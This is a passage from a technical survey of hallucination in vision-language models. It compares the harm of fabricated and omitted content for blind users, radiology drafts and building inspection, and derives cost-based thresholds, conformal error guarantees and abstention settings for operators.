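Another option is to retrain the model to check itself. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1.3 million examples in which a special token marks incorrect phrases. As it writes, the resulting model, REVERSE, goes back and tries again whenever the probability of this token exceeds a threshold. On AMBER with LLaVA-1.5, the standard threshold gave a CHAIR of 6.0% and a Cover of 52.2%. Lowering the threshold tenfold reduced CHAIR to 4.0% and Cover to 26.9%.

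The same threshold affects question answering. When the image did not contain enough information to answer a question, the stricter setting raised accuracy from 10.7% for the original model to 58.8%. On answerable but visually difficult questions, accuracy fell from 39.5% to 18.7%, because the model declined to answer many that it could have got right.

| Method | Labels or training | Access to the model | Computation | Published settings |
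|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier-guided decoding | About 4,000 automatically labelled mentions per model | Attention in every head | 1.6 times greedy decoding | Curve |
| Reward-guided decoding | About 30,000 preference pairs, plus a ready-made detector | Sampled text only | 5 to 11 times greedy decoding | Curve |
| REVERSE | 1.3 million examples | Retraining of the model | Retries in 63% of AMBER captions | Curve |
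| HallE-Control | About 33,000 captions | Final activations | One extra layer | Four points |
| *HaloProbe* with deletion | Labelled captions of 2,500 photographs | Attention and word scores | One call to an editing model | Single point |
| Logit-lens check | None | Attention and activations | A rewrite when the check flags an object | Single point |

Operators who can access a model only through a company's interface cannot use most of these methods, because such interfaces do not normally provide attention weights or activations. Reward-guided decoding, however, needs only to sample several continuations of a partial caption. Its reward models also work with different captioning models, whereas each captioning model needs its own verifier.

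The verifier is more practical for someone who runs an open-weight model and has little computing power to spare. On NoCaps, it left 85% of captions unchanged at the 90% setting.

A published curve lets an operator choose a balance to suit the application and makes methods easier to compare. At the same CHAIR of 4.4% on AMBER, reward-guided decoding covered 60.8% of the objects and the verifier covered 50.8%. The unsteered models in the two studies differed by less than two points of coverage, so the gap is probably due to reward-guided decoding's recall reward and greater computation. But reward-guided captions were more likely to contain at least one fabrication (25% against 19%), as expected given that they mention more objects.

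At a CHAIR of 2.8%, the logit-lens check covered 51.2% of objects and the verifier 38.2%. This favours the logit-lens check for strict settings on LLaVA-1.5. However, only one point has been published for the logit-lens check, so it is unclear how much coverage an operator could gain by accepting a few more fabrications. Varying the similarity the check requires between the decoded words and the object would be a simple way to find out.

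## What each error costs the people who rely on the output

To choose a sensible balance between fabrication and omission, an operator needs to know how much harm each error does, which depends on the reader. A radiologist who reads a draft describing a collapsed lung can check the X-ray, but a blind person who hears that a pill bottle says "100 mg" usually can't check the label. Researchers have counted errors and recorded how people respond to them in descriptions for blind and low-vision people, drafted radiology reports and safety inspection. They have rarely traced an error to the harm it caused, so the operator has to judge the harm partly from what the reader would do next.

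### Descriptions for blind and low-vision people

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2016), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues gave six blind Twitter users 14 posts with machine-written captions, four of which were completely wrong. The participants knew a program had written the captions and that some would be wrong, but when a caption didn't fit its post, they tended to invent an explanation that connected the two. One caption described a photograph of Hillary Clinton walking on stage as a man doing a skateboard trick. A participant who had said she trusted the captions only 50% decided the skateboarder must be an older man, which made sense of the post's text, and said she would probably have shared the post.

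In a follow-up experiment with 100 visually impaired people, some captions stressed the chance of being right and others the chance of being wrong. Stressing the chance of being wrong lowered trust in captions that didn't fit the post, but only from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale.

Regular users of newer apps are more sceptical. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people, who said they checked the output by touching items, shaking cans, asking sighted people and trying a second app. One app identified an item as a possible ice pop, but the user could feel that it was corn on the cob. Participants avoided tasks that were hard to check, such as looking for stains on clothes. Fabrication therefore does harm even when nobody believes it, because people stop using the app for things it might do well. In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), 14 users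 of the app Be My AI described similar limits and often went back to human helpers because of them.

Checks of this kind only work on what the output states. One participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues found that Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for reading text and describing scenes, read out the words beside a checkbox on a form without mentioning the checkbox. Someone who doesn't know the form has a checkbox has no reason to look for one.

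Users also miss many false statements even when they look for them. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), 12 blind and low-vision people looked for a recognition system's mistakes by photographing objects from different angles and against different backgrounds. They found only half of the mistakes, and did no better on a second attempt. One reason may be that users blame their own lighting or camera work instead of the model, as people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often did when a low-stakes answer was wrong.

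Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed count of errors in daily life in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o, photographing whatever they wanted described and asking follow-up questions. The researchers graded the app's responses to the 549 questions answerable from the photographs.

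| Response | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 56.6% |
| True but incomplete | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 14.4% |
| Declined to answer | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question or failed technically | 4.0% |

False answers were more than three times as common as true but incomplete ones. However, not every false answer was a fabrication. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had any blue mould on it. The app answered that none was visible, and a friend nearby then saw some. Missing the mould is an omission in detection terms, but in a yes/no answer an omission becomes a false denial that the user may act on, whereas a caption would just leave the mould unmentioned.

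The app's opening descriptions did much better, and 91.8% of them contained no fabrication. However, the prompt asked for a single sentence, and the score counted only fabrications, so omissions did not lower it. Participants asked follow-up questions about 68% of their entries, and one compared getting all the information to pulling teeth.

Questions about text were the riskiest. The app gave answers with false content to 34.6% of the 156 such questions, including wrong medicine dosages and cooking times, and declined to answer another 17.9%. Participants still rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. They typically gave low ratings when they could check the answer at once, for example by asking a sighted person, so the average reflects only the errors they noticed. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes would be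 no easier to notice.

Missing detail can make people suspicious. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims about nine difficult images. With a single description per image, the participants correctly identified only 7 incorrect claims in 45 trials, and rated the descriptions' reliability at 5.78 out of 7. Of the 24 things they flagged, 13 concerned missing detail, such as a medicine description without the dosage. They noticed these omissions because they knew what a medicine label or a graph should contain.

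When participants instead got a summary of how nine descriptions from three models agreed and differed, they identified 63 incorrect claims and rated reliability at 3.93. Nine descriptions contain more wrong claims than one, which probably accounts for part of the increase. The comparison also made some omissions look like fabrications. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models' descriptions included it.

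Users disagree about which error they prefer. In the interviews by MacLeod and colleagues, one participant wanted less information if it was reliable, while two wanted more even if some was wrong, including one who had just learned how wrong some of the captions were. A participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues wanted best guesses with caveats instead of silent omissions. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), seven blind and low-vision people compared professional and AI-written audio descriptions of videos. They preferred the AI version in 13 of 28 comparisons, particularly for visually dense videos, where they valued its exhaustive lists of objects and on-screen text. These groups are small, and people who can't detect most fabrications may underestimate the harm from added detail.

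### Drafted radiology reports

Radiology has formal schemes for separating the two errors. In *CRIMSON* (2026), a false finding is an abnormality in the drafted report but not in the reference report, and a missing finding is the reverse. If both reports mention the abnormality but disagree about its location, size or certainty, the disagreement is an attribute error. It matters only if it could change the patient's treatment or management, so calling a small abnormality "large" counts but calling it "tiny" does not.

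The reference report is usually one that a radiologist wrote during normal work, and it can also omit findings. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists re-read X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. The original reports had left out up to 43.8% of the hearts that at least one of the two considered definitely or probably enlarged. That standard is lenient, but as with COCO's missing labels, a model that correctly reports an enlarged heart that the reference omits is marked down for a false finding. Experts also disagree about what a report should have included. When two radiologists marked errors in 200 reports for *RadRef* (2026), the rank correlation between their judgements of omissions was 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

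Many false findings are harmless. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in reports, intending each one to be clinically significant, and four radiologists then logged 1,582 errors. The radiologists graded 71% of the false findings as insignificant, the same share as for all errors, so the false findings were no milder than the rest.

Omissions seem to be more common than fabrications, for both models and radiologists. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest X-rays in which reviewers noted missed findings in 18.5% of evaluations of AI reports and 17.8% of evaluations of radiologists' reports, and false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively.

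In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for five specialised models. They used chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients who also had a CT scan the same day, and treated the CT scan as the truth. Three chest radiologists also graded every report against the X-ray without knowing who or what had written it. The last column of the table gives the share of these gradings that found an unacceptable and clinically significant disagreement.

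| Source of the report | Lung opacity, H | Lung opacity, F | Fluid around the lung, H | Fluid around the lung, F | Serious disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 78% | 29% | 68% | 8% | 5.3% |
| Radiologists | 61% | 15% | 43% | 3% | 13.9% |
| MedGemma | 77% | 52% | 72% | 25% | 16.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | 51% | 17% | 44% | 9% | 24.5% |
| MedVersa | 39% | 13% | 48% | 3% | 25.9% |
| Lingshu | 16% | 11% | 21% | 10% | 43.0% |

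AIRead and the radiologists were equally good at telling whether lung opacity was present (d′ of 1.3 for both), and nearly equal for fluid around the lung (1.9 and 1.8). AIRead found more cases of both mainly because it used a more liberal criterion for reporting them (−0.11 against +0.38 for lung opacity). The graders still clearly preferred its reports.

The graders were also fairly tolerant of MedGemma, which reported lung opacity in about half of the patients who had none. It received fewer serious disagreements than MAIRA-2 and MedVersa, which made far fewer false alarms but missed more. This suggests the graders considered omissions worse than false alarms. The grading scale may have encouraged this view, because its levels of disagreement are worded as kinds of "miss". The models also differ in sensitivity and on other findings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criterion.

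The hit rates look worse than they should, because a CT scan shows abnormalities that an X-ray can't. The radiologists worked partly during a national strike that increased their workload, which may have lowered their results. The paper's affiliations include Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead.

Lim and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 0.3% for AIRead, but they count only information that a single frontal X-ray could not provide, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. They don't count false reports of lung opacity, which AIRead made for 29% of the patients without an opacity. A hospital that judged the model by its hallucination rate alone would not expect these errors.

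The harm from a wrong draft also depends on how well the radiologist checks it. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed 11,980 X-ray readings in which radiologists started from an AI draft during normal care. Documentation efficiency improved by 15.5%, and other radiologists' ratings of accuracy did not change. This is reassuring about errors overall, but an unchanged average could hide a shift from one kind of error to the other. Radiologists can check a false finding by looking where the draft places it, but to catch an omission they must search the whole image as if there were no draft.

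### Inspecting buildings and sites

In safety inspection, most of the measured errors are omissions. Zhou's unsteered model made only omissions in the earthquake test. Zhou also cites a comparison in which Claude 3 Opus missed 71% of construction hazards and OpenAI's o3 missed 67% when given no examples. In another cited test, on real site photographs, a commercial safety agent missed 28%. Newer models have replaced Claude 3 Opus and o3. Without false-alarm rates, we can't tell whether the misses in these three results come from a strict criterion or poor sensitivity.

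Missing damage can do far more harm than reporting damage that isn't there. If a model misses a cracked column, people may go back into a building that could collapse, and the "safe" label gives nobody a reason to look again. If it reports a crack that isn't there, an inspector makes a wasted visit. A false report does more harm if the label takes effect without a visit, because it then keeps people out of a home they could use.

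Steering also causes more false alarms for each extra hazard it finds when real hazards are rare. More than half of the buildings in Zhou's test were unsafe, but suppose only 50 of 1,000 were. At the rates Zhou measured, steering the model with the fear direction would find about 24 more of the unsafe buildings, but would also send inspectors to about 340 safer ones, or 14 needless visits for each extra unsafe building found. That may still be worthwhile after an earthquake if there are enough inspectors. If there aren't, the needless visits delay urgent ones, which can leave people in danger.

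### When each error is the cheaper one

Omission is most clearly preferable to fabrication when the reader can't check a statement, would act on it directly and can tell that something is missing. Reading a dosage to a blind person is a good example. A wrong number can lead to a wrong dose, but if the number is missing, the person can ask again, take another photograph or call someone who can see. Omission is also preferable in a caption that someone is about to share, because a fabrication can embarrass them and a missing background detail rarely does.

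Omission can mislead when the reader takes silence as information. A description of a ready meal that leaves out the allergy warning may sound complete, and a person with a nut allergy could reasonably conclude that there was no warning. Leaving out the warning is then as dangerous as inventing a "nut-free" label. Marking part of the packet as unreadable avoids both errors but makes the model less useful. In the diary study this loss of usefulness was considerable, because the app sometimes refused to read a letter for one participant and read similar private details aloud for another.

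Fabrication is a less harmful error than omission when someone who can see will do a quick check of what the model asserts but won't look for what it omits. This is true of a list of possible hazards for a site inspector, and of a draft report that a radiologist will compare with the X-ray. The advantage disappears if the reader stops checking, or if the check is expensive, such as a further scan. It is also smaller for findings that rarely need treatment.

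Which error does more harm can differ between questions, even about the same photograph. For "Is there any mould on this cheese?", a false "Yes" wastes some cheese, but a false "No" may make someone ill, so the model should say "Yes" on little evidence. For "Is this the 100 mg tablet?", a false "Yes" may lead someone to take the wrong medicine, while a false "No" leads them to check again, so the model should say "Yes" only on strong evidence. An app that uses one criterion for both questions will be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

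## Choosing an operating point

An operator who can say how bad fabrication is relative to omission can calculate how much evidence the model should need before it asserts that an item is present. This threshold also depends on how often the items are present, so two operators who use the same model and weigh the errors the same way may still need different thresholds.

### From costs to a threshold

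Let C_F be the cost of a fabrication, C_M the cost of an omission, and p the probability, given the evidence, that an item is in the image. If the model asserts the item, the expected cost is (1 − p)C_F. If it leaves the item out, the expected cost is pC_M. Asserting is therefore cheaper when

p > C_F/(C_F + C_M)

Elkan derives a more general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) and notes that acting on the less likely possibility can be best. If an omission is five times as harmful as a fabrication, the threshold is 1/6, so the model should report a hazard that has only a one in five chance of being real.

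The same rule can be written in terms of the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is present are the odds before looking at the image multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The model should therefore assert when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [P(absent)/P(present)] × [C_F/C_M]

and, if the two distributions have equal variances,

c = ln β/d′

Suppose two operators use the same model, with a d′ of 2.12, and one item in five is present in their images. One operator lists possible hazards for a site inspector and judges that an omission is five times as bad as a fabrication. The other answers blind people's questions about medicine labels and judges that a fabrication is five times as bad as an omission.

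| | Hazard list | Medicine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability needed to assert | 17% | 83% |
| β | 0.8 | 20 |
| Criterion c | −0.11 | 1.41 |
| Hit rate H | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.17 | 0.007 |
| Omissions per 1,000 items | 24 | 128 |
| Fabrications per 1,000 items | 136 | 5 |

If the less serious error has a weight of 1 and the more serious one a weight of 5, the weighted errors for medicine labels total 154 per 1,000 items at the threshold chosen for that task. The total would be 607 at a neutral threshold (c = 0) and 704 at the threshold for the hazard list. For the hazard list, a neutral threshold is almost as good as the best one (260 against 258), because the rarity of the items nearly cancels the heavier weight on omissions.

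A model that never asserted anything would give the medicine-label operator a loss of 200, and even the best threshold reduces that loss by less than a quarter. With a d′ of 1, the best criterion would be about 3.0 and the model would report fewer than 1% of the items present, so no threshold could make a model this insensitive useful for the task.

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the penalties for errors and the base rate affect the decision only through their product. Quadrupling the odds of absence has the same effect as quadrupling the penalty for fabrication, so an operator can't copy a threshold from another deployment just because the penalties are similar.

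The two costs also need consistent baselines. C_F is how much worse a false assertion is than correctly saying nothing, and C_M is how much worse an omission is than a correct report. Suppose an inspector's visit costs 1 whether or not the hazard is real, and missing a real hazard costs 10. Then C_F is 1 but C_M is 9, because a correct report would also have led to a visit. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a widely used dataset on bank loans, where the cost of refusing a loan depended on whether the customer would have repaid it, even though the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

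C_F and C_M are average costs, and individual errors can be much more or less harmful. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) observe in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that signal detection research usually ignores this variation. An operator who particularly wants to avoid rare disasters can set the cost of the type of error that causes them above its average.

The probability rule requires accurate probabilities, though not equal variances. A model's yes/no margin is in log-odds, but a margin of ln 4 does not guarantee that the item is present 80% of the time. Even a probability that is accurate on a balanced benchmark needs the base-rate adjustment described earlier. If only a fifth of items are present in deployment, a probability of 80% becomes 50%. The adjustment assumes that present items look the same in deployment as in the benchmark, and that absent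 items do too. If the scores rank items well but are inaccurate as probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the threshold empirically.

### Confidence targets

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

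p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

This is the cost rule in another form. Abstaining when the answer would have been right gives up 1 point, so C_M = 1, and the penalty for a wrong answer is C_F = t/(1 − t). Substituting these values gives C_F/(C_F + C_M) = t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which does not fit its formula. For the medicine labels, t would be 5/6 and the penalty 5 points.

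The proposal is a response to benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", where a guess can never score worse than abstaining. According to the paper, the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application. An operator with a particular application can base the penalty on how harmful a fabrication would be there compared with an omission.

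The paper leaves open whether existing models follow a stated target. An operator can test this by asking the same questions with several targets and checking whether the model abstains more and makes fewer errors as t rises. A model given no target still has a default threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained half of the time when its calibrated confidence was about 77%. By the formula, this is the right policy if a wrong answer is about 3.3 times as bad as withholding a right one. An operator who keeps a model's default accepts the ratio it implies, which may not suit the application.

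### A procedure for choosing the setting

When the probabilities are uncertain, an operator can choose the setting from a labelled sample:

1. Draw images and requests at random from the deployment. For each image, label the relevant items as present or absent, including those the model does not mention. Split the images into two groups.
2. Run the model on the first group across the whole range of its control, whether that is a threshold on the yes/no margin, a steering strength or the strictness of a claim checker.
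3. Plot the omission rate against the fabrication rate, with a confidence interval for each.
4. Fix either a cost ratio or a cap on one error.
5. With a cost ratio, choose the setting that minimises C_F × fabrications + C_M × omissions. With a cap on fabrication, choose the setting with the fewest omissions among those whose upper confidence limit is below the cap.
6. Measure both errors at that setting on the second group.
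7. Repeat the process when the model, the prompt or the kind of image changes.

The Python library scikit-learn has a tool that finds the cut-off with the lowest weighted error for ordinary classifiers. It also works with yes/no margins, but for captions the operator must count fabrications and omissions separately at each setting.

The confidence limit in step 5 matters because the observed error rate can fall below the cap by luck. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a method without such a limit in *Look Again Before You Abstain*. The method chose its threshold from the observed error rate, and its error rate exceeded the cap on about half of 300 random splits of the data.

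A cap on fabrication is easier to state than a cost ratio, but every cap implies a ratio. For the model in the example, capping the false-alarm rate at 1% gives c ≈ 1.27 and a hit rate of 42%, which is the best setting if a fabrication is about 3.7 times as bad as an omission. Capping the fabricated share of assertions at 1% is much stricter: it requires c ≈ 2.49 and lowers the hit rate to 8%. That setting is best only if a fabrication is about 49 times as bad as an omission, so an operator who considers that ratio too high should choose a looser cap.

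### How many examples a 1% cap needs

To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, an operator needs 299 independent examples without an error, and each error raises the number required. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n examples would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299.

| Errors found | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
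| 3 | 773 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good model may well fail such a small test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 299 examples. With about 2,000 examples, the operator can allow up to 12 errors, and the same model passes roughly 80% of the time.

The examples needed to check a cap depend on which rate is capped. To check a cap on the false-alarm rate, the operator needs absent items, and if four items in five are absent, about 370 questions provide enough. Checking a cap on the fabricated share of assertions takes many more questions, because only assertions count as examples. At the strict setting above, the model asserts only about 15 of every 1,000 items, so the operator would have to ask more than 19,000 questions to get 299 assertions, though only the assertions would need labels.

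Testing several thresholds on one sample also increases the number of examples required. With 17 thresholds, the operator can keep the same overall confidence by dividing the permitted 5% risk of a mistake by 17, which raises the minimum from 299 examples to about 580. If the operator chooses one threshold first and tests only that one on a separate sample, the minimum stays at 299.

Claims about the same image are not fully independent, so Xu and colleagues used one claim per image for their exact guarantees. Labels also need checking, because a 1% cap is meaningless if more than 1% of the labels are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein found that 1.7% of POPE's "No" labels were wrong.

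A weaker kind of guarantee needs fewer examples. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) limits the miss rate to α by sorting the scores of n images that contain fire or smoke and setting the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. A new image of fire or smoke is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most α. 99 images are enough for a 1% limit.

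The operator can limit fabrication in the same way by ranking the scores of absent items and setting the threshold near the top. But this limit holds only on average across calibration samples. An unlucky sample can produce a threshold with an error rate well above 1%, whereas the test with 299 examples limits the chance of approving such a threshold to 5%. Each method limits only one type of error. The fire detector's threshold, for example, was set using only images with fire, so its false-alarm rate is not limited.

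### Separate thresholds for different content

A single limit on the error rate can hide large differences between kinds of content. If 80% of a model's claims are about objects and 20% are about text, an overall error rate of 5% is compatible with 1% of the object claims and 21% of the text claims being false. An operator who needs reliable claims about text should set a separate threshold for them. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, with error limits for separate groups. The drawback is that each group needs its own labelled sample.

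Some content also needs a different score. Xu and colleagues scored each claim by how much its likelihood under the model fell when a black image replaced the photograph. This worked fairly well for claims about whether an object was present (AUROC about 0.84), but was close to chance for claims that one object was to the left or right of another (0.57). Both objects are in the photograph, so removing it lowers the likelihood of the correct and the reversed claim about equally.

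For these claims, they compared the photograph with its mirror image instead. Mirroring makes a correct "left of" claim false, so its likelihood should fall. This comparison raised the AUROC to 0.77. Turning images upside down did not work for "above" and "below", probably because upside-down scenes are too unlike the model's training data. The AUROC there was 0.50, which means the score did not separate true claims from false ones, so no threshold would have helped.

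An operator can also weight errors by type and limit the total points for each response instead of the number of errors. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave a wrongly identified object 3 points and a wrong colour, position, action or count 1 point. For invoices, it gave wrong amounts and dates 3 points, wrong items or fields 2, and misspellings 1. These weights are judgements, and an operator should choose them with the readers in mind.

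### Abstaining on a question

A model that can only answer "Yes" or "No" must choose one even when the evidence is weak. Allowing it to answer "I can't tell" adds a third option with its own penalty, C_A, such as the time it takes to get another photograph. If C_A is low enough, the model should say "Yes" when p is above 1 − C_A/C_F, "No" when p is below C_A/C_M, and "I can't tell" in between.

Suppose the medicine-label operator sets C_A at 0.5, half the cost of an omission. The model should then say "Yes" above 90%, "No" below 50% and abstain otherwise. Per 1,000 items, it would abstain 111 times, fabricate 2 items and wrongly deny 68. The total cost would fall from 154 to 136, even though the model's evidence would be no better.

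Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and accepted only answers above a confidence threshold. The error rate among accepted answers fell from 23.6% to 9.4%, while the share of questions answered fell from 98.7% to 63.7%. (Research on abstention calls this share "coverage", which is different from a caption's coverage of an image.) Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 23 to 6 and correct ones from about 75 to 58, so the threshold withheld roughly one correct answer for every error it prevented.

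A threshold chosen on good images may not suit poor ones. When Ortiz reduced the video frames from about 18 to 6, the model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not reflect how much evidence it has. However, the threshold still limited errors in this test by rejecting more answers. The share of questions answered fell to 53.7%, and the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%.

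A strict limit on the error rate can leave a model able to answer very few questions. In *SIEVES* (2026), the model Pixel-Reasoner got about 51% of a set of visual questions right. With a selector trained to judge the visual evidence for each answer, it could answer 9.9% of the questions at an error rate of 10%, 4.0% at 5%, and none at 1%. With its answers ranked by log-probability instead, it could answer only 0.2% at an error rate of 10%.

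Developers can also train a model to abstain, which fixes its balance between fabrication and omission during training. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such models with ones that abstain below a confidence threshold, adjusting the threshold until both answer the same share of questions. The same matching rule applies to steering methods.

### Conformal limits on errors

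Conformal methods use the scores of labelled calibration examples to set a threshold that guarantees a limit on an error rate. They do not assume that the scores follow any particular distribution. The fire-alarm threshold above is a simple example.

ConfLVLM, the method of Li, Yan and colleagues, applies the idea to free text. The vision-language model writes a response, and a language model splits it into separate claims. A scoring function rates how well the image supports each claim, and the software deletes claims that score at or below a threshold τ. The operator chooses τ using n calibration images. For each image, they find the lowest threshold that brings the response's total error within a tolerance, then they sort these thresholds from lowest to highest. If they set τ to the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, at most a fraction α of new responses should exceed the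 tolerance. With 400 images and a 10% limit, τ is the 361st threshold.

With a tolerance of zero, ConfLVLM reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses that contained an error from 87.8% to about 10%. The paper's abstract describes these figures as error rates of claims, but in the detailed results they are shares of whole responses. The guarantee does not limit omission, because an empty response counts as error-free. In a later comparison, ConfLVLM deleted every claim in 57% of LLaVA-1.5's responses.

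That comparison comes from *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026). Its method asks the vision-language model itself whether each claim is true and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, whereas ConfLVLM scored claims with a separate image-text model. The table shows the results for descriptions of COCO photographs, with the new method in the last two columns.

| Model | Responses deleted entirely, ConfLVLM → IntroConformal | False claims deleted | Share of deleted claims that were true |
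|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57% → 25% | 97% | 59% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65% → 23% | 95% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 51% → 13% | 94% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 42% → 0% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30% → 0% | 79% | 88% |

The new method left far more responses with at least some content. But most of the claims it deleted were true, especially with the newer models, which make fewer false claims to begin with. The published rates suggest it deleted about half of Qwen3-VL's claims, though it deleted no response entirely.

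Part of the loss comes from the method's conservative statistics. The method limits the average share of false claims in a response, nominally to 10%. After a correction for trying many thresholds, the guaranteed limit was 17%, with 90% confidence. The actual rates on these photographs were 3.6% to 6.5%, so a less strict threshold might have met the limit and kept more true claims. The method's statistical bound would also be a poor choice for a 1% limit, because at 95% confidence it would need about 15,000 calibration images even if none contained an error.

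Xu and colleagues cap the share of asserted claims that are false. On a set of claims about objects, half of them true and half false, a 5% cap meant that LLaVA-1.5 could assert only 18% of the claims. They describe this as abstaining on 82%, but that figure includes false claims that the model should have withheld. The model asserted about 34% of the true claims (the hit rate) and about 2% of the false ones (the false-alarm rate). The filter therefore withheld about two thirds of the true claims, which is still a heavy loss.

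Their remedy is to show the model five enlarged sections of the image when the score for a claim is borderline, and to keep the highest score. A small cup may be easier to recognise in an enlarged section, but extra views also give a fabricated cup more chances to score highly. When the researchers kept the old threshold, the error rate exceeded its limit on all 300 splits. Recalculating the threshold from the new scores restored the guarantee.

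The table gives the share of claims LLaVA-1.5 could assert while maintaining 90% confidence that the limit held. Before filtering, 20.6% of the claims in the captions were false.

| Limit on false claims | Test claims, one look | Test claims, extra looks | Captions, one look | Captions, extra looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% | 24% | 34% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% | 75% | 74% |

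Extra looks help with both the test claims and the captions only at the 10% limit. At 5%, the result for test claims is worse because the procedure must also choose which claims to look at again, and accounting for this choice makes the statistical test stricter. On POPE's adversarial questions, a version without a strict guarantee could assert only 2% to 9% of claims at a 10% limit, depending on which of four models it used.

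All these guarantees assume that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, or at least that the two sets are statistically interchangeable. They apply to the whole stream of images, so they don't guarantee that any particular response is reliable. They also require the model to stay the same, so an operator who uses a model through a company's interface may have to recalibrate whenever the company updates the model.

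The guarantees depend on the accuracy of the labels, which in these studies came partly from other AI models. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 5% of their calibration labels at random, the share of responses deleted entirely rose from 25% to 54%, and flipping 15% raised it to 77%. The random errors made the filter stricter because they made the model look less accurate than it was. Systematic errors could make the filter too lenient, for example if the labelling model tended to accept the vision-language model's fabrications.

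An operator can try to limit both errors. *CARE* (2026) does so for medical summaries, with one controller for hallucination and another for omission. But it may be impossible to meet both limits at once. To keep false alarms below 1% and omissions below 10%, a model needs a d′ of about 3.6 under the usual assumptions, so no calibration method can meet both limits for a model with a d′ of 2.12.

### The cost in usefulness and the case for hedging

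*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that eliminating hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. The paper discusses text-only models answering factual questions without outside tools. Such a model's confidence may be well calibrated and still not show which of its answers are wrong. If it gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but no confidence threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

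A utility-error curve plots the share of correct answers a model keeps against its error rate as it abstains more. In one simulation, the model starts with 25% errors and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing errors to 5% means discarding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at about 0.95. Published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

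The standard detection formulas reproduce the 52% and 28% if the error rate means wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. By that definition, the model with an AUROC of 0.71 gives 36 correct and 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, so 12% of its answers are still wrong. Under the same formulas, reducing that share to 5% would discard about 94% of its correct answers. An operator should check which definition a published curve uses before reading a setting from it.

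The basic argument also holds for images, but how many true statements a stricter threshold removes depends on the model and the task. The attention-based verifier described earlier had an AUROC of about 0.93 for objects in captions, well above the range for factual questions. A model can also re-examine an image for evidence, whereas a text-only model without tools cannot look up a fact it never learned. Yona and colleagues accept that models of images and other media still have substantial room for basic improvement. Their claim that models may never separate truth from error well enough is a conjecture, and they acknowledge that better ways of reading a model's internal signals could weaken it.

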